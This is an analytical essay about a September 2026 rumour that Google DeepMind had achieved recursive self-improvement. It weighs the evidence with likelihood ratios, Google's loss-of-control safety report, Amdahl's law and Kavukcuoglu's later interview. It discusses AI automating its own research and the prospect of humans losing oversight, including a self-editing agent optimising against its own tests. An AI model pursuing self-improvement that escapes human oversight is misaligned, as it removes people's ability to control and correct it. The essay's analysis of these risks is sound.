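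Lyra later said that people should read Google's blog and look at the gaps between Flash releases. This remark refers to the same public material and is the best clue to what Lyra meant by RSI. Doshi and Popa's sentence describes the middle sense, and nobody can tell from a release schedule whether people are still involved. If RSI was "obvious" from these two things, it was probably not RSI in the strong sense. Lyra may have known more and pointed to the blog because it was safe to mention. But a reader who treats the blog and Lyra's hint as separate reasons to believe the rumour may be counting the blog twice.

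Google's leaders spoke about the Flash models in similar terms, but their statements were reported only after the September post. IT之家 reported in October that Brin saw the trend towards recursive self-improvement in them, and The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported a related statement by Koray Kavukcuoglu in November.

### The case for belief and the case for doubt

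Xinzhiyuan made the fullest case for believing the rumour, arguing that the screenshot fitted the reports about Brin and the sentence on Google's blog perfectly. But someone inventing a screenshot would read the same reports and choose a name to fit them, so we would expect a good fit whether or not the screenshot was real. An odd detail that nobody could have guessed, and that Google later confirmed, would have been stronger evidence.

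Xinzhiyuan argues that a traditional cycle in which people train, evaluate and retrain a model takes at least three months, so people could not keep up with Google's recent pace of a new Flash version every three weeks.

This argument is strong only if Google started each model after finishing the one before, and it may not have. Four teams that each take twelve weeks and start three weeks apart can release a model every three weeks without any loop. A company can also release several versions of the same underlying model, each with additional training. According to tbreak, the knowledge of 3.8 Flash extends to March 2026 in some fields but only to January 2025 in others, which would fit an older model trained further on newer material. Google stated that the loops saved time, and they may have, but outsiders cannot work out how much from the release dates.

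Xinzhiyuan also proposed a test, saying that Google's sentence about recursive loops would be more than rhetoric if Gemini 3.9 Flash appeared on schedule after another three weeks. But teams working on staggered releases could also keep to that schedule, so another quick release would only slightly favour Xinzhiyuan's explanation.

Xinzhiyuan also argued that Google's signal differed in kind from its rivals', because OpenAI and Anthropic had only described AI helping people with research. But the same article mentions that OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training stages of a smaller model, saving researchers weeks of work. This is not obviously less than what Google described on its blog, and nobody took it to mean that OpenAI had completed the self-improvement loop.

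Xinzhiyuan adds that AI has recently passed four milestones on the way to automated research, including running a training loop on its own and writing core code for production systems. Researchers had made forecasts about these milestones only a year earlier. This is a fair reason to think that recursive self-improvement was getting closer everywhere, but not to single out Google, which Xinzhiyuan says had fallen behind.

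Other people who sounded convinced were not relying on Lyra. Elvis, the founder of the AI education group DAIR.AI, was reacting to Google's release when he called Gemini 3.8 an early result of the RSI "flywheel". Chubby came to believe the rumour because of Dario Amodei's statement about the whole industry.

凤凰网's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), an article from the technology site cnBeta, stressed on 13 September that the story came mainly from industry rumours and that Google had not confirmed it. It described Google as only "close to" achieving RSI and did not mention Lyra. It suggested that the rumour also spread because Amodei had just called for AI development to slow down and OpenAI had agreed, so people were looking for a breakthrough that might explain the concern.

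There was also an older argument about whether Google was trying to achieve RSI at all. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, Alberto Romero argued that the company was no longer really competing with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the newsletter Turing Post, he reasoned that Hassabis believed in world models (AI systems that learn how an environment behaves) rather than RSI, and was steering Google accordingly. If this were right, the hint would be very surprising. Romero called his argument "informed speculation". Turing Post objected that Brin, his co-founder Larry Page and chief executive Sundar Pichai decided Google's direction, and that their actions suggested the opposite. The reports about Brin support Turing Post's view. According to Xinzhiyuan, Hassabis had also stepped down as head of Google DeepMind on 5 August, so his views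 mattered less by the time Lyra posted.

A better reason for doubt is that a working loop can stop producing gains. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, observe that self-improving systems tend to get better for a while and then level off. Where they level off depends mainly on how good the system is and how well people measure improvement. Their example is an AI agent that edits its own code, runs a set of tests and keeps whichever version passes more of them. Once a version passes every test, the score can't rise, even if the code could still be much better. Google's loops could therefore have been real and useful without leading to the accelerating progress people hoped for or feared.

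None of these observers cited an earlier leak by Lyra that had turned out to be right. They argued from Google's blog, the screenshot, the reports about Brin or the state of the industry, so their arguments would be no stronger or weaker if Lyra had never posted.

### How far the hint should change a reader's mind

The effect of a hint on a reader's belief depends on how likely Lyra was to post it if the claim was true, and how likely if it was false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by this ratio:

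odds after the hint = odds before the hint × likelihood ratio.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before the hint, a reader thought there was a 10% chance that Google DeepMind had achieved RSI in the strong sense, which is probably generous but keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that there was a 30% chance Lyra would post the hint if it was true. The reader's updated estimate then depends on how likely Lyra was to post the same hint if it was false.

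| | Cautious leaker | Leaker who hints easily |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the hint if the claim is true | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of the hint if the claim is false | 10% | 24% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.25 |
| Belief before the hint | 10% | 10% |
| Belief after the hint | 25% | about 12% |

In 1,000 hypothetical situations like this, the claim is true in 100 and false in 900. A cautious leaker posts the hint in 30 of the true cases and 90 of the false ones, so 30 of the 120 hints are right, or 25%. A leaker who hints more readily posts it in the same number of true cases but in 216 of the false ones, so only 30 of 246 hints are right, or about 12%.

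Lyra could have posted the hint even if the claim was false. Lyra could have read too much into Google's blog, misunderstood the name of a model, repeated what someone else had said, or meant RSI in a weaker sense. The subject was also popular at the time, and Der Spiegel (2026) wrote that few ideas were exciting AI experts as much. All this suggests a ratio nearer to 1.25 than to 3, although nobody can calculate the real one.

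Twenty correct model names would not necessarily raise the ratio much. They would make it more likely that Lyra had access to Google's systems, but an account with access could find names containing "rsi" whether Google had achieved RSI or was only working on it. The probability of finding such names would go up in both cases, and the ratio could stay almost the same.

The record would be more useful if it showed that Lyra had kept quiet about several exciting rumours that later proved false. Readers would then have some reason to think that the account does not post hints lightly. Earlier claims about Google's training methods, not just its model names, would also help if Google had later confirmed them.

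The same method shows why it matters whether Lentils was independent. If the screenshot also had a likelihood ratio of 3 and was independent of Lyra's hint, the two ratios would multiply to 9, and the reader's belief would rise from 10% to 50%. If Lentils had made up the screenshot to match the hint, the belief would stay at 25%.

The reader's starting probability also matters. A reader of Google's blog might already have been 90% sure of RSI in the middle sense, and a ratio of 3 would raise this to about 96%. The same ratio would raise a 1% probability of RSI in the strong sense to about 3%. To move someone from 10% to 90%, the hint would have to be 81 times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false. Detailed records of a loop that had run for months without people might be that strong as evidence, if outsiders could check them.

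## What Google disclosed later and whether it bears out the hint

Google gave two accounts of its AI-driven research in the twelve weeks after Lyra's post. In October, the company reported that AI had not significantly sped up its research as a whole. On 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind credited recursive self-improvement (RSI) with much of Gemini's recent progress. The two statements seem at first to conflict, and one can be quoted in support of the hint and the other against it.

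### The safety report of October 2026

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) accompanied the first model of the Gemini 4 family. In the chapter on loss of control, the danger that people can no longer oversee or stop an AI system, Google assesses how far AI has taken over AI research and development (R&D). It reports that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some components of the work are becoming automated, while humans remain involved.

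"End-to-end" means the whole path from an idea to a finished model. Google could therefore have saved a lot of time on one step, such as writing code, and still have reached the first finding.

The way the company's programmers worked did change greatly. Citing the safety report, Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, writes that AI was producing more than 75% of the laboratory's production code and that the share of code changes with heavy AI input rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. These months lead up to Lyra's post, so the report is better evidence about the hint than anything Google said in November.

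The same percentage had been public since April, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generated 75% of all new code at the company and that engineers approved it, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives the earlier shares as 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025. Those figures cover all of Google, whereas the 75% in the safety report covers the laboratory.

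Such shares also depend heavily on what a company counts. In the month when Pichai gave a share of 75% for Google, fewer than half of DeepMind's code changes involved heavy AI input. DeepMind may have used AI less than the rest of Google did, or AI may have written most of the lines in a minority of large changes.

### Why more AI-written code need not mean faster research

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how the slow parts of a process limit its overall speed. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes

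1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose, as an invented example, that writing code takes up 20% of the time needed to develop a model, and that AI makes it five times as fast. The whole process then becomes 1/(0.8 + 0.04) ≈ 1.19 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time at all, the factor would only be 1.25, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for training runs and check the results. Pistillo and colleagues quote a figure from Anthropic that shows the problem in practice: sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for a human.

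Google's own example is AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini writes programs, automatic tests score them, and Gemini modifies the better ones. According to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), AlphaEvolve sped up one matrix operation in Gemini by 23%, which shortened training by about 1%. By the formula above, that operation must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. A model did help to train its successors, but the effect would have been too small to notice in the release schedule.

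### The Gemini 4 releases

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first of the new models on 30 September, 19 days after Lyra's post, and said it would be "rolling out soon". The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already tested the model. It matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the firm's index and scored 12 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only selected users could try it (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The wider run of releases began on 13 October, the day Google published a blog post about the model's safety (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

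| Model | Date | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Argon | 13 October (announced 30 September) | Coding, business tasks and cyber defence |
| Carbon | Between 13 October and 18 November | Hard problems that need long reasoning |
| Hydrogen | Between 13 October and 18 November | Everyday tasks, at high speed |
| Neon | 18 November | A compromise between Carbon and Hydrogen |

The descriptions of the last three models come from *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026). Four models in 36 days is fast even compared with that summer's Flash releases, though models in one family can share much of their development.

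Argon must have been close to finished when Lyra posted. DeepTech深科技 reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis in August, later said the gap between Google's internal and public models had been large before Argon came out. So someone with access to internal checkpoints on 11 September could have tried a model far better than anything Google had released, and might have attributed the improvement to RSI. That would fit Lyra's story about API keys. But Lyra's known posts do not name or describe Argon, though a leak like that would have been easy to check.

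### The Financial Times interview

The Financial Times published Kavukcuoglu's interview on 29 November. According to The News International, he described RSI as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and faster releases. He also said Google would never completely give up human oversight, because it was wary of losing control of a superintelligence.

The newspaper's headline was "Google DeepMind chief says recent leap in AI capabilities is from self-improvement", as listed in the sources of Techkoll's *Deepmind-chefen säger att AI:ns självförbättring ligger bakom Googles senaste språng* (2026). The headline makes a stronger claim than "a major factor", which leaves room for other causes. Faisal points out that the interview never directly quotes Kavukcuoglu saying "recursive self-improvement". The phrase is the newspaper's summary, and the article gives no figure for how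 much the technique helped.

As in September, the claim grew as it spread. Some viral posts claimed that DeepMind had "cracked" self-improving AI, the same verb Xinzhiyuan used in its headline about Lyra's hint. Faisal mentions a fact-check that compared eight such claims with the interview text and found that the text supported three of them.

The press mostly explained recursive self-improvement in its weak sense. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, defines it so broadly that AlphaEvolve would already qualify.

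Kavukcuoglu had been more precise in a Google DeepMind podcast shortly before. According to DeepTech深科技, he described a loop in which researchers look for new data, architectures and algorithms, form hypotheses, run experiments, and then train and select candidate models. The loop would be complete if AI did all of this by itself and used the new model to start the next round. Google had not got that far. But AI agents already controlled part of the computing power for Gemini's development and used it to run their own experiments, as Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) also reports. Kavukcuoglu expected the agents' share to grow.

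The podcast's host, the mathematician Hannah Fry, asked whether agents that are good at improving one approach could ever discover a better one. Her example was the switch from recurrent neural networks to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Kavukcuoglu thought AI might manage something like this but had not seen it happen. He also didn't know whether RSI would keep accelerating or run into diminishing returns.

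### How both statements can hold

Changes between October and November explain little of this. Kavukcuoglu said in the podcast that each generation of Gemini draws on at least a year of research, and that six or seven months earlier the team had settled on the directions that were now producing results. Much of the work on Gemini 4 therefore took place before or during the months that the safety report covers. Argon, the subject of that report, is one of the four models whose quick succession he was explaining.

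In October, Google assessed the speed of research from beginning to end, whereas in November, Kavukcuoglu talked about better models and more frequent releases. These are different quantities, because a company can release models more often without doing research any faster. Kavukcuoglu said that while one team builds the current Gemini, others are working on the next two generations, and that Google may release six models in the time it takes to prepare one generation. Xinzhiyuan's argument from the three-week gaps did not account for this overlap.

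The improvement in quality is harder to reconcile with the October finding. If AI caused much of the improvement, research should have gone noticeably faster than it would have without AI. Maybe it did, but the gain fell short of what Google calls "significant". AI may also have made up for the loss of Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals and other senior researchers, who left the company during the same period. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

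Google also had reasons both to understate and to overstate acceleration. Strong acceleration counts as a danger sign in a safety report and would raise questions about safeguards, but in a newspaper interview it is good news for investors, who had taken about half a trillion dollars off Alphabet's market value in a single day in October over worries about AI spending, according to Faisal. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies disclose such information voluntarily, irregularly and by their own measures, so outsiders can't resolve the question by comparing numbers.

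In both October and November, Google described research in which AI did a growing part of the work and people were still involved, so its accounts agree on the point most relevant to Lyra's hint.

### The identifier and the missing Flash model

Google is not known to have confirmed that "rsi-model-liverl-le", the identifier in Lentils' screenshot, ever existed. Kavukcuoglu's description of agents that run experiments with their own share of computing power does not authenticate it. Such agents would need models to experiment on, and an engineer might well give one of those models a name like this, but the description is consistent with many other names.

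Xinzhiyuan's proposed test failed on its own terms, because no Gemini 3.9 Flash appeared around 23 September, three weeks after the release of Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis was still comparing Argon with 3.8 Flash, and Google's next four releases all belonged to Gemini 4. Google may simply have moved its people and computing power to the new generation, so the result doesn't show that the loops described on its blog were only rhetoric.

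### The score under each meaning of RSI

The hint is scored the same way as leo's prediction about Astra. Lyra gave no model name or date, so only the capability needs a score.

| Sense of RSI | Criterion | Outcome | Score | Easy to guess? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | AI assists the researchers who build its successors | True before the post | Right | Yes, it was common knowledge |
| Middle | Automated loops improve models under human direction | True before the post | Right | Yes, from Google's blog |
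| Strong | The loop runs without people | Not achieved by the end of November | Wrong | – |

A statement from Google supports the weak sense. In the month of the hint, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quoted Google as saying that it used AI in "almost all work" that involved writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas.

The evidence for the middle sense is Google's statement of 2 September about recursive loops, and Kavukcuoglu's remarks about agents with their own computing power support it. OpenAI uses the term in a similar way. Pistillo and colleagues quote it as allowing that RSI could occur "even while people remain involved". The score doesn't measure how much the loops achieved. Judging by the safety report, they had not yet made research much faster overall.

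The hint does not hold in the strong sense. Pistillo and colleagues divide AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions, and consider the transfer to AI complete only when people no longer do any of the three. Google engineers were approving AI-written code, at least in April, and in November people at the company were still deciding where the research should go. The leading companies expect to complete the transfer in 2027 or 2028.

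The congratulations in the post do not fit into the table. People usually congratulate others on something that has just happened, but Google has disclosed nothing that points to a milestone on or shortly before 11 September. If Lyra had a particular event in mind, that part of the claim is still unresolved.

### Whether readers had good reason to believe it

The scores above don't settle how readers should have reacted in September, because people can have poor grounds for believing a claim that turns out to be true.

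Readers who took the hint in the middle sense had good grounds, but these came from Google's blog rather than from Lyra. Those who took it in the strong sense relied on an unfamiliar account and an unverified screenshot. Even if Google had announced in November that a loop had been running without people since August, they would have been right only by luck.

Kavukcuoglu's remarks in the interview are evidence of what Google was doing, but only weak evidence of what Lyra knew when it posted its congratulations. An account with a source at Google and an account that had only read the company's blog could have written the same three letters on 11 September, and the interview would support both equally.
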